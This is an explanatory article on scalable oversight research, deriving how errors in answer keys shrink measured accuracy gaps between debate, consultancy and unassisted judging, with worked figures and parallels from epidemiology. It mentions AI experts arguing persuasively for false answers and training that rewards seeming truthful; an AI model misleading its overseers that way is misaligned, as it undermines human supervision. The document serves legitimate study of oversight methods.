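# How errors in the answer key shrink measured differences between AI oversight protocols

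## How oversight protocols are compared, and what the answer key does

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems standing in for them, can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Much of the work concerns oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures for a weaker judge to decide whether a stronger system's answer is right. Researchers compare protocols by putting questions to judges under two or more of them and counting how often the verdicts match an answer key, a list of answers written in advance. The answer key contains mistakes, which make it harder to see which protocol works better.

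Developers need oversight protocols because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

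A recent case from mathematics shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI system's answer is correct. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal AI model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two related papers, and reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helps run First Proof, a test of AI systems, told Scientific American that its first round had taught the team how difficult it can be to check whether the results are correct. If specialists struggle to check such results, a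 rater without their training needs help, and the obvious source is another AI system as capable as the one being supervised, which may also be unreliable.

### What the judge sees under each protocol

In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, hypothesizing that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, and in most versions the judge can question the expert. Most studies assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In "open" consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. In the baseline, unassisted judging, the judge answers without an expert's help. Both experts and judges may be people or AI systems.

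| Protocol | Who argues | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two experts, for opposing answers | The question, the possible answers, both experts' arguments and their replies to each other |
| Consultancy | One expert, for an assigned answer | The question, the possible answers, one expert's arguments and its replies to the judge |
| Open consultancy | One expert, for the answer it chooses | The same as in consultancy |
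| Unassisted judging | Nobody | The question and the possible answers |

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran all four with large language models as experts and judges. Some questions were about an article that only the experts could read. For those questions, the researchers added a condition in which the judge answered alone with access to the whole article, which shows roughly how well a fully informed judge would do.

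Other teams vary the details. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model writes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each judge answers alone and then again after the debate or consultancy, so the first answer serves as the baseline.

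### One experiment from start to finish

Michael and colleagues at New York University ran an early study, with data from February to August 2023, that is simple enough to serve as a running example. Its questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. The researchers kept only hard questions, where most annotators who had 45 seconds with the story had chosen wrongly but every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the marked answer. They cut the four options for each question to two: the answer marked correct and the wrong option that the untimed annotators had most often picked as the best distractor.

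All the stories were public-domain science fiction, about 27,700 characters long on average, and the judge never saw them. Because the plots are invented, general knowledge hardly helps the judge. In 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. The study did not test judges without assistance, but these estimates suggest that an unassisted judge would have done little better than chance.

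In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one of the options. They wrote opening statements at the same time, then the judge and debaters took turns. Each debater's turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotes that the platform verified. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the answer marked correct, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1, and one who continued twice and finished at 90% on the marked answer would score about −0.25. This rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe and for stopping when another round would teach them little.

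Consultancy used the same kind of question but only one expert, with twice the length limit so that the judge received up to the same amount of text per round. The expert was randomly assigned an answer to defend, with a 50% chance that it was wrong. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which the system under supervision argues for a falsehood and nobody contradicts it. Critics think this design makes consultancy artificially weak, since a consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy as their baseline.

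Nineteen people served as experts and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. They completed 154 human debates (155 according to an appendix table) and 96 human consultancies. Judges chose the marked answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04 on a standard test of proportions). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer got the judge to accept it 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no such difference between debate and consultancy. Later experiments by other teams have had mixed results.

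The comparison was imperfectly controlled because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, after months of debates, and the pool of participants changed over that time. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.0487, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Two uses of the answer key

Researchers score judges' verdicts against the answer key. When Michael and colleagues report that a judge was right, they mean that the judge chose the option the question writer had marked as correct. They told judges to work out which option that was, and they showed everyone the answer after each session. Judges could therefore learn the habits of question writers as well as how to weigh arguments.

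Researchers also use the answer key to assign the experts' roles. In the New York study, the "honest" debater defends the answer marked correct, and a consultancy counts as dishonest when the consultant defends the other option. Kenton and colleagues likewise ran each assigned consultancy twice, once with the consultant arguing for the answer marked correct and once for the alternative.

Suppose a story supports answer B, but the question writer marked A by mistake. The records then list the debater defending A as honest, and they list a judge who correctly picks B as fooled by a liar. In a consultancy on the same question, a session labeled "honest" is one in which the expert argued for the false answer. Even a faultless analysis of the results would rest on these wrong labels. Something like this happened in New York, where the debaters themselves doubted some of the marked answers.

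Studies differ in how much they rely on the answer key to assign positions to debaters. Elasky and colleagues assigned no positions, so they needed a key only for scoring. They used programmed tests for code and exact target solutions for logic puzzles, after finding that most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or noisily labelled. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments and assigned the statements to the debaters. They then used their own list of true and false beliefs to sort the judges into "grounded" and "erroneous" groups, so a mistake in that list would misclassify judges as well as debaters.

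### True accuracy, measured accuracy and the gap between protocols

A judge's true accuracy under a protocol is how often the judge is right, and measured accuracy is how often the judge matches the answer key. The two are equal if every answer marked correct in the key is right, but they can differ if some are wrong. The key error rate is the share of questions whose marked answer is wrong. The figures of 84% and 74% are measured accuracies. The true accuracies are unknown, because finding them would take a better key.

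The accuracy gap, written Δ, is the difference in accuracy between two protocols, and it too has a true and a measured version. In the New York study the measured gap is 10 percentage points in favour of debate. The gap bears on whether a developer who can use either protocol should prefer one. A single accuracy depends not only on the protocol but also on the difficulty of the questions, the plausibility of the wrong options and what the judges already knew. The human judges of Carro and colleagues reached 57.6% after a debate, compared with 84% in the New York study, but they had started from 41.3%, on questions chosen so that about half the judges would hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Their lower final accuracy therefore does not show that their debates were worse. Comparing two protocols on similar questions with similar judges removes most of these influences, because they shift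 both accuracies in the same direction.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to comparing protocols by accuracy, because a judge who simply believes whatever a mostly truthful model chooses to claim would score very well while exercising no oversight. They also argue that beating assigned consultancy proves little, because it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They would instead measure how much a protocol rewards an expert for telling the truth. Their measure is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after an expert argues for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after an expert argues for that one. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the measure is about 0.29.

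This is a serious objection to some choices of baseline, but researchers still need the answer key. To compute the measure, they must instruct one simulated expert to argue for the truth and another to argue against it, which requires knowing the correct answer.

### How much of a measured gap could be chance

If the New York team had repeated its study with fresh questions and the same participants, it would have found a somewhat different gap. The standard error is the typical size of that variation from one repetition to the next. The published figures allow a rough calculation. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates means about 130 matching verdicts, and 74% of 96 consultancies means about 71. Before rounding, the gap is then 10.5 points, and its standard error is

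√(0.844 × 0.156 / 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 96) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 points. This treats the sessions as independent, which they were not quite, since some shared a story or a question.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the New York data, the interval runs from almost exactly 0 to about 21 points, so the data are consistent with a debate advantage of 20 points and with one too small to matter. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two protocols did not differ. Here it is about 4%.

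Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Power rises with the number of sessions and the size of the true difference. If debate really raises accuracy from 74% to 84% and the answer key is perfect, a study with 154 debates and 96 consultancies has only about a 50% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. Researchers usually plan for a power of 80%. Before recruiting anyone, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and the judge's prior belief with 80% power. They went on to collect 507 decisions.

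Random errors in the answer key tend to shrink the measured gap between two protocols. An error is random in this sense if its chance does not depend on the question, the protocol or the judge's verdict. When one occurs, a judge who reached the correct answer is marked wrong, and a judge who was misled is marked right. The better protocol leads judges to the correct answer more often, so it loses more points to these errors. The chance variation around the measured gap stays about as large as before. A study with enough questions to detect the true gap may therefore have too few to detect the smaller one, and its authors may report that two protocols perform alike when one is better.

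## Why random key errors shrink the gap

Take a set of questions with two options each, one of them right, and an answer key with random errors on a share e of the questions. A judge with true accuracy a can then match the key in two ways. The judge may be right where the key is right, which happens on a share (1 − e)a of the questions. Or the judge may be wrong where the key is wrong, and then the two must agree, because there is only one false answer to agree on. This happens on a share e(1 − a). Measured accuracy, written a′, is the sum:

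a′ = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a).

Set against true accuracy, the judge loses a share ea, the right verdicts that count as wrong, and gains a share e(1 − a), the wrong verdicts that count as right. A judge who is right more often has more to lose and less to gain. Collecting the terms in a gives

a′ = e + (1 − 2e)a.

For two protocols with true accuracies a₁ and a₂, the e at the front is the same and drops out of the difference:

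a₁′ − a₂′ = (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₂) = (1 − 2e)Δ.

The attenuation factor λ is the measured gap divided by the true gap. For two-option questions with random key errors at rate e, λ = 1 − 2e. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 questions and a key with 100 random errors.

| True accuracy | Right verdicts | Right verdicts that count as wrong | Wrong verdicts that count as right | Measured accuracy |
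|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50.0% |
| 74% | 740 | 74 | 26 | 69.2% |
| 84% | 840 | 84 | 16 | 77.2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

A judge who guesses stays at 50%, because the key errors mark as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The judge at 74% drops by 4.8 points and the judge at 84% by 6.8, so a true gap of 10 points becomes a measured gap of 8.

The 74% and 84% in this example are the measured New York accuracies, though the example treats them as true. It makes more sense to solve the formula for true accuracy, which gives a = (a′ − e)/(1 − 2e). If 10% of the New York key were wrong at random, the true accuracies would be 80% and 92.5%, and debate would be ahead by 12.5 points rather than 10.

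The last row of the table shows the highest score a judge can expect. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this limit for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. When labels are wrong at a rate ε, a classifier's expected agreement with them is at most 1 − ε, and under mild conditions a perfect classifier reaches that limit. In the paper's toy example, a quarter of the labels are wrong and the perfect classifier scores 75%. A judge who matches 88% of a key with 10% errors is therefore close to perfect, although the score seems to leave room for a better protocol.

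The better protocol keeps the higher expected score as long as e is below one half, because 1 − 2e is then positive. At e = 50%, every protocol has an expected score of 50%. Above that, the order reverses. With 60% of the key wrong, for example, the judge at 84% would score 43.2% and the judge at 74% would score 45.2%. No published key is anywhere near that bad, so the practical concern is how much the gap shrinks. At e = 45%, a 10-point gap would shrink to 1 point, which no oversight experiment of the usual size could distinguish from zero.

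If the true gap between two protocols is zero, random key errors leave the measured gap at zero on average, whatever e is. If there is a true gap, they can hide it.

### The same result, question by question

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same factor in a way that shows more clearly which key errors shrink the gap. They study how to spend a limited budget for human labels when trying to find the better of two classifiers. Each classifier gives one of two answers to each item, as a judge does under each of two protocols, and the labels serve as the answer key. They write q for the chance that a label is right, so q = 1 − e.

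For each question they define a gap indicator, G. It is +1 if the better protocol matches the key and the worse one does not, −1 if the worse protocol matches and the better one does not, and 0 if the two verdicts are the same. The average of G over all the questions is exactly the measured gap. If the worse protocol has true accuracy p, the better one has p + Δ, and the errors of both protocols and of the key are all independent of one another, then

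G = +1 with probability qΔ + (1 − p − Δ)p,

G = −1 with probability (1 − q)Δ + (1 − p − Δ)p,

and G = 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves an expected value of (2q − 1)Δ, which is (1 − 2e)Δ.

With p = 74%, Δ = 10 points and again 1,000 questions, these expressions give about 218 questions that only debate gets right under a perfect key and about 118 that only consultancy gets right, so debate leads by 100. The two verdicts are the same on the other 663. If a random 10% of the key is wrong, about 34 of the errors fall on the 337 discordant questions, those on which the verdicts differ. Each of these errors gives credit to the protocol that was wrong instead of the one that was right. Debate loses credit for about 22 questions and gains credit for about 12, so the count becomes 208 to 128 and its lead shrinks to 80.

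A wrong key entry on a discordant question takes a point from the protocol that answered correctly and gives it to the other, changing the difference between their scores by two points. This accounts for the 2 in 1 − 2e.

The other 66 or so errors fall on questions where both protocols led to the same verdict, so they change both measured accuracies by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. Dorner and Hardt note in a footnote that label accuracy on such questions does not affect the comparison. Only the error rate on discordant questions affects the gap. This rate equals the overall error rate when errors are random but can differ greatly from it when they are not.

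Random key errors shrink the gap even when the two protocols' results are correlated, as they are likely to be, since a hard question tends to be hard under both debate and consultancy. Let b be the share of questions on which only debate leads to the right answer and w the share on which only consultancy does, so that Δ = b − w. Random key errors turn b into (1 − e)b + ew and w into (1 − e)w + eb, so the measured difference is (1 − 2e)(b − w) for any b and w. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, only debate is right on 120 and only consultancy is right on 20, so the two succeed or fail together on the other 860. At e = 10%, the counts become 110 and 30, and debate's lead again falls from 100 to 80.

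Random key errors shrink the gap between two protocols even though both share one key. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether language models can write code with a prescribed running time and memory use, argues, however, that a wrong label is wrong for every model at once, so it lowers all scores together and largely cancels in the difference between two models. In a simulation that varied only the label errors, the standard deviation of that difference was 1.8 to 3.0 times as large when each model had its own set of errors as when the models shared one.

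Random key errors shrink the gap between two models in proportion to its size. On two-option questions, a random error rate of 16% would turn a 3-point gap into one of about 2 points, so an error rate much larger than the gap doesn't necessarily swamp it. The errors cancel completely on questions where the two models agree, since a wrong key changes both scores equally, but not on two-option questions where they disagree, since a wrong key then credits the model that answered incorrectly.

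### More than two options

With more than two options, a wrong verdict can differ from a wrong key. Suppose each question has k options and a wrong key is equally likely to mark any of the k − 1 false ones. Researchers who study learning from faulty labels often use this model. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019), for example, defines symmetric noise this way, with probability 1 − ε for the true class and ε/(k − 1) for each of the others.

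A right verdict still matches the key with probability 1 − e. A wrong verdict matches only if the key is wrong and the marked option happens to be the one the judge chose, which has probability e/(k − 1). So

a′ = (1 − e)a + (1 − a)e/(k − 1),

and the coefficient of a, which is the attenuation factor, is

λ = 1 − e − e/(k − 1) = 1 − ek/(k − 1).

For k = 2 this is 1 − 2e again, and for k = 4 it is 1 − 4e/3.

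| Key error rate | λ, two options | λ, four options | A true 10-point gap, two options | A true 10-point gap, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 9.0 points | 9.3 points |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 8.0 points | 8.7 points |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 6.0 points | 7.3 points |

Four-option questions lose less of the gap at the same error rate because a misled judge gets credit less often. With very many options, or with open-ended answers, a wrong verdict almost never matches a wrong key, and λ approaches 1 − e. With four options, the protocols also stay in the correct order at higher error rates, as long as e is below 75%, and a guessing judge still scores at chance, which is 25%.

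Assuming an even spread is optimistic, because multiple-choice questions usually have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, and it is likely to mislead both the question writer and the judge. Let c be the chance that a wrong verdict picks the marked option when the key is wrong. The factor is then λ = 1 − e(1 + c). If the wrong keys and wrong verdicts are independent and at least one of them is evenly spread, c equals 1/(k − 1). If everyone who errs picks the same option, c is close to 1 and four-option questions behave like two-option ones. At e = 10%, the factor lies between 0.80 and 0.90, and the even-spread value for four options is 0.87.

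In all these expressions, λ is the chance that a right verdict matches the key minus the chance that a wrong verdict does. With a perfect key, these chances are 1 and 0, so λ is 1. λ is 0 when the key is useless, because right and wrong verdicts are then equally likely to match it, and no gap is left to measure.

### Where the algebra comes from

Medical statisticians worked this out decades before anyone compared AI oversight protocols. They usually work with a 2 × 2 table, whose columns are two groups of people and whose rows are two outcomes, such as sick and healthy. The standard test for a difference between the groups assumes the outcomes are recorded correctly. In 1954 Irwin Bross asked how errors in the outcomes affect the test's conclusions. He noted that some classifications, such as whether a patient lived or died, carry almost no risk of error. A diagnosis is less certain, and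 a large mental health survey may have to classify people by questionnaire because nobody can send a psychiatrist to each of them.

Two years later Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb gave the formula for the shrunken difference. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), restate it as

P₁′ − P₂′ = (P₁ − P₂)(1 − φ − θ),

where P₁ and P₂ are the true rates of disease in two groups, P₁′ and P₂′ are the apparent rates, φ is the share of sick people whom the study classifies as healthy, and θ is the share of healthy people whom it classifies as sick. The formula requires φ and θ to be the same in both groups. To apply it to oversight, read "protocol" for "group" and "right verdict" for "sick". A key error makes a right verdict count as wrong, so φ = e. With two options it also makes a wrong verdict count as right, so θ = e, and the factor is 1 − 2e.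 With k options and an even spread θ is e/(k − 1), which gives the other formula.

In medicine φ and θ are seldom equal, so the total number of errors can be a poor guide to the shrinkage. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analyse the readings of three radiologists who each looked for thickening of the lung lining in the X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. By their estimates, the second reader missed 35.6% of the true cases and raised a false alarm for 3.5% of the other men. Only about 5% of the men had the condition, so this reader was wrong about roughly 5% of all the men. But the factor is 1 − 0.356 − 0.035 ≈ 0.61, so a comparison between two groups of workers based on those readings would show about three-fifths of the true difference. With a two-option key that has 5% random errors, a comparison would show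 nine-tenths. The oversight case is simpler because a single kind of mistake, a wrong entry in the key, produces both φ and θ.

Gullen and colleagues also considered errors in group membership, as when a heart disease study records some smokers as non-smokers. If the groups are equally large, and both group membership and outcomes have 10% error rates in each direction, the measured difference falls to 64% of the true one (0.8 × 0.8). Oversight researchers mostly avoid group errors because they know which protocol they ran. But when they compare "honest" with "dishonest" consultancies, they use the key to label the sessions, so errors in the key put some sessions in the wrong group. Suppose judges accept the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. If 10% of the key is wrong, a tenth of the sessions in each group belong in the other, so the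 measured acceptance rates are 85% and 45%, and the difference falls from 50 points to 40. The factor is 0.8 rather than 0.64 because only the group labels contain errors. Researchers don't need the key to see whether a judge accepted the consultant's answer.

Investigators who know the error rates can correct the apparent rates, which puts the estimate back on the right scale but does not recover the lost statistical power. Dividing by 0.8 enlarges the chance variation in the same proportion, so the study is no better at detecting a difference than it was before. Gullen and colleagues mistakenly suggested in the 1968 paper that this correction could recover the power without a larger sample.

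Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, applied this idea to evaluating classifiers with cheap test data. They assumed that the human labeller has a known error rate and is statistically independent of the classifier, as the formula a′ = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a) does. They asked how many noisy labels are worth as much as one perfect label for estimating a single classifier's accuracy, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. Dorner and Hardt extend the analysis to comparing two classifiers.

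### Measures that shrink by the same factor, and measures that do not

The factor λ applies to a difference in accuracy. Researchers also report ratios, which key errors affect differently. The next table assumes true accuracies of 84% and 74%, two-option questions and e = 10%.

| Comparison of debate with consultancy | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 10 points | 8 points |
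| Ratio of accuracies | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Ratio of error rates (consultancy to debate) | 1.63 | 1.35 |
| Odds ratio | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The odds of a right verdict are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio compares these odds under the two protocols. Random key errors don't shrink the odds ratio or the ratio of error rates by a fixed factor. The distortion depends on how accurate the judges are, and it is worst when they are very accurate. If one protocol gives 99% accuracy and the other 95%, the second produces five times as many errors. A key with 10% random errors gives measured error rates of 10.8% and 14.0%, so the second protocol appears to produce only 1.3 times as many. The difference in accuracy still shrinks by its usual factor, from 4 points to 3.2.

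Correcting for classification errors can change ratios much more than differences, as a clinical trial shows. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalyses a trial of sildenafil that counted a man as a responder if his questionnaire score at week 12 was in the normal range. An earlier validation study had found that the questionnaire correctly identified 97% of men with normal function and 88% of the others, so 1 − φ − θ was 0.85. Correction reduced the response rate from 48% to 43% in the treated group and from 14% to 2% in the placebo group. The difference grew from 0.34 to 0.41, while the ratio of the response rates grew from 3.5 to 18.8 and the odds ratio from 5.8 to 32.1. The ratios changed so much because nearly all the apparent responders on placebo were misclassified, and a ratio is very sensitive to a small denominator.

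Errors leave a ratio unchanged in one case. In a hypothetical trial with response rates of 80% and 40%, Cappelleri and Chambers find that the ratio stays at 2 however many responders the questionnaire misses, as long as it never counts a non-responder as a responder. The equivalent in oversight is a question with so many possible answers that a wrong verdict never matches a wrong key. A protocol with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of (1 − e)a, so the ratio of two protocols' measured accuracies equals the true ratio, while the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − e.

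Their second example shows how to check an estimate of e. For a different definition of response, the validation study had found that 74% of true responders were correctly identified. But 76% of the treated men counted as responders, so the correction produced a negative number of non-responders. Similarly, if judges match 92% of a two-option answer key that is assumed to have 10% random errors, the formula gives them a true accuracy of 102.5%. Unless this is due to chance, either the key has fewer errors than assumed, or its errors are not random and the judges share them.

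On two-option questions, the factor 1 − 2e applies not only to accuracy but also to the average of any score that changes sign but not size when the key marks the other option. Replacing accuracy with the log-probability measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose doesn't prevent the shrinkage, because a wrong key swaps the measure's two terms and so reverses its sign. If the measure's true value is 0.29 on every question, a key with 10% random errors gives an average of 0.23.

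### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is short because it assumes a good deal:

- Each question has exactly one right answer, and it is among the options that the judge can choose. Where the New York key was wrong, the true answer may have been among the two options that the team dropped, and then no verdict could be right.
- The judge always chooses an option. If a protocol allows the judge to abstain, abstentions match nothing, and their share needs a term of its own.
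- The chance of a key error is unrelated to whether the judge is right. Errors that gather on hard questions break this assumption. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a version of the k-option formula that allows the error rate to vary from item to item, and an extra term appears, the covariance between the error rate and the classifier's chance of being right. It vanishes when the error rate is uniform.
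- The judge has not learned the key's mistakes, as the New York judges had a chance to do.
- The error rate is the same for both protocols. This is automatic when both use the same questions. When they use different ones, it holds on average if the researchers assign questions to protocols at random. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of medical screening, traces most of the bias in such comparisons to false positive rates, and in particular to the difference between the two groups' rates.
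- With more than two options, either the wrong keys or the wrong verdicts are spread evenly over the false options.
- A key error changes the score and not the experiment. Debate satisfies this, since the experts defend both answers whichever one the key marks. So does consultancy if the consultant has an even chance of defending either. If researchers meant the consultant to be wrong in 30% of sessions and a tenth of the key was faulty, the consultant would really be wrong in 34%, and the true accuracy under the protocol would itself be different.

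Even when all of this holds, 1 − 2e describes the average over many repetitions of a study. In a single study, the measured gap can be larger than the true gap by chance.

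## How often the keys are wrong, and in what way

The factor 1 − 2e assumes that whenever the key is wrong, the judge's other option is right. Many faulty questions don't fit this assumption and shrink the measured gap less. The shrinkage therefore depends on the mix of faults in the key as well as their number.

### Three kinds of bad question

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) audited MMLU, a widely used set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Annotators checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the key marked that option. The same checks identify three kinds of bad question in a two-option test.

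With a swapped key, the right answer is the other option shown. Some MMLU entries have this error because of a copying mistake, where the source gives B as the answer and the data set has C. Other questions have no right option. Gema and colleagues suggest that this can happen when someone cuts five options to four and drops the right one; the New York team cut four to two. An unsettled question has no single right answer, because the wording is unclear or more than one option is defensible. In one MMLU logic question, one formula is marked correct and an equivalent formula, which differs only in its brackets, is marked wrong. Many of the law questions assume American law without saying so.

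Let s be the share of questions with a swapped key and u the share of the other two kinds together. Let Δ be the true gap on questions that do have a right answer among the options, and suppose the swapped keys fall at random. The sound questions, a share 1 − s − u, add (1 − s − u)Δ to the measured gap. On the swapped ones every right verdict counts as wrong, so the better protocol's lead becomes a deficit of the same size, and they add −sΔ. On the remaining share u the judge has nothing to get right. A protocol can outscore another there only by steering judges towards the marked option for some reason other than its truth, and if neither does so, these questions add nothing. The sum is (1 − 2s − u)Δ, so

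λ = 1 − 2s − u.

The next table shows the scores behind this, again taking 84% and 74% as the true accuracies.

| Kind of question | Debate matches the key | Consultancy matches the key | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 84% | 74% | +10 points |
| Swapped key | 16% | 26% | −10 points |
| No true option | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 |
| Unsettled | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 |

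Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are bad. Debate's lead falls from 100 questions to 80 if all 100 have swapped keys, to 85 if half do, and to 90 if none are swapped. So if an auditor reports only the total error rate e, λ could be anywhere from 1 − 2e to 1 − e.

Cutting questions from four options to two changes the mix of key errors. Suppose the key marks the wrong option on a share w of the four-option questions, and the team keeps the marked option and one other chosen at random. The other option is the true answer a third of the time, which gives a swapped key. Otherwise the question has no true option. The loss is then 2 × w/3 + 2w/3 = 4w/3, the same as in the four-option formula with wrong verdicts evenly spread. A team that keeps the most tempting alternative, as the New York team did, probably keeps the true answer more often, which moves the loss towards 2w.

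MMLU's virology questions are an extreme case. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57 of the 100 they checked: 33 had a wrong answer marked, and most of the rest were unclear or had several right answers. If the true answer were always kept when each question was cut to two options, λ would be 1 − 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.10, and a true gap of 10 points would show up as 1 point. If the option kept alongside the marked answer were picked at random, λ would be 0.32.

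### What bad questions do under each protocol

In a debate on a question with a swapped key, one expert still defends the true answer. If debate works, the judge chooses that answer and is marked wrong. Judges in assigned consultancy are marked wrong for the same reason, but less often, because they find the truth less often. In open consultancy, the outcome depends mostly on the expert. An expert who knows the answer will argue for it, and if the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the verdicts match the swapped key in only 10% of sessions. An expert who makes the same mistake as the question writer will argue for the marked option, and the judge will be marked correct for accepting a false answer. In a debate on the same question, the judge would still hear an argument for the true answer.

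When no option is true, both debaters must defend something false, and assigned consultancy scores 50% against the key almost regardless of how persuasive the consultant is. The consultant is equally likely to be assigned either option. If the judge accepts the assigned option with probability r, whichever it is, the verdict matches the key with probability r when the consultant defends the keyed option and 1 − r when the consultant defends the other, which averages to 1/2.

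Debate has no such guarantee, because the marked option is usually one that a competent person believed was true, and it may be easier to defend. Open consultancy is even less protected. Suppose the expert picks the marked option on 70% of the questions without a true answer, because it can guess what the writer intended, and the judge accepts the expert's choice 90% of the time. Verdicts then match the key in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of sessions. If debate stays at 50% and such questions make up a tenth of the test, open consultancy gains 1.6 points over debate without being any better at finding the truth.

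Unsettled questions work in much the same way. Both debaters can quote good evidence, and a careful judge would stay near even odds if the task did not require a choice. In open consultancy, the expert again has an advantage if it can work out which reading the writer had in mind.

If g is the difference between the two protocols' scores on the questions in the share u, the measured gap is (1 − 2s − u)Δ + ug. In a forced choice between two options, g has to be large to matter. At u = 10%, a 10-point difference on these questions moves the measured gap by 1 point.

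### When both proposals are wrong

Experiments in which neither expert has a right answer show how large g can become. In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported tests in which two AI debaters each wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it, and a weaker model judged both. The judge could accept both solutions or reject both. In the matching form of consultancy, the judge also read two solutions with speeches for each, but the experts did not answer one another. On programming tasks where both solutions were wrong, with GPT-5-mini as the expert and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after consultancy.

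Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident opponents, each with a reply to the other's objections, and concludes that one of them must be right. Across all the rounds of this kind of debate, the judge endorsed 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 39% in consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the solutions, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts.

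With a g of about −50 points, the assumption that such questions add nothing fails badly. If debate led by 10 points on every other question and rounds like these made up a tenth of the test, the measured lead would be 9 − 5 = 4 points. However, the experiment is limited evidence about two-option tests, for two reasons. First, the New York judges could not reject both answers, and they knew in every session, consultancies included, that the key marked one of them as right. Second, the programming tasks were not bad questions in the sense used above. They had right answers that the experts failed to find, so a judge who rejected both solutions deserved the credit. The result applies most directly to tests that let the judge reject every option, where u should not be assumed harmless.

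It is also uncertain whether both solutions really were wrong, because some of the automated tests that graded them were faulty. In a paper from May 2026, the same two researchers and Naman Goyal (Elasky and colleagues) describe a task whose instructions count both the first and the last day of a date range, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten, and the judge endorsed them, but the test accepted only nine and failed both. The records make it look as if two wrong solutions fooled the judge, but the actual error was a swapped key.

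The two accounts differ on how much of the effect comes from cases like that. The May paper attributes the 90% figure to faulty tests and specifications rather than to any weakness of debate. The February report attributes it to the judge's credulity and says the tasks came from a test set the researchers had already cleaned. That first cleaning found 171 broken tests and 208 ambiguous specifications, but the later review flagged 646 of the 1,140 original tasks, so the cleaned set probably still had faults. In the May paper's main experiments, which used code with better tests and logic puzzles, debate lowered the judge's rate of endorsing wrong answers by 7 to 10 points in the three of five model pairings where it helped. That fits the faulty-test explanation, but the models and the form of debate had also changed.

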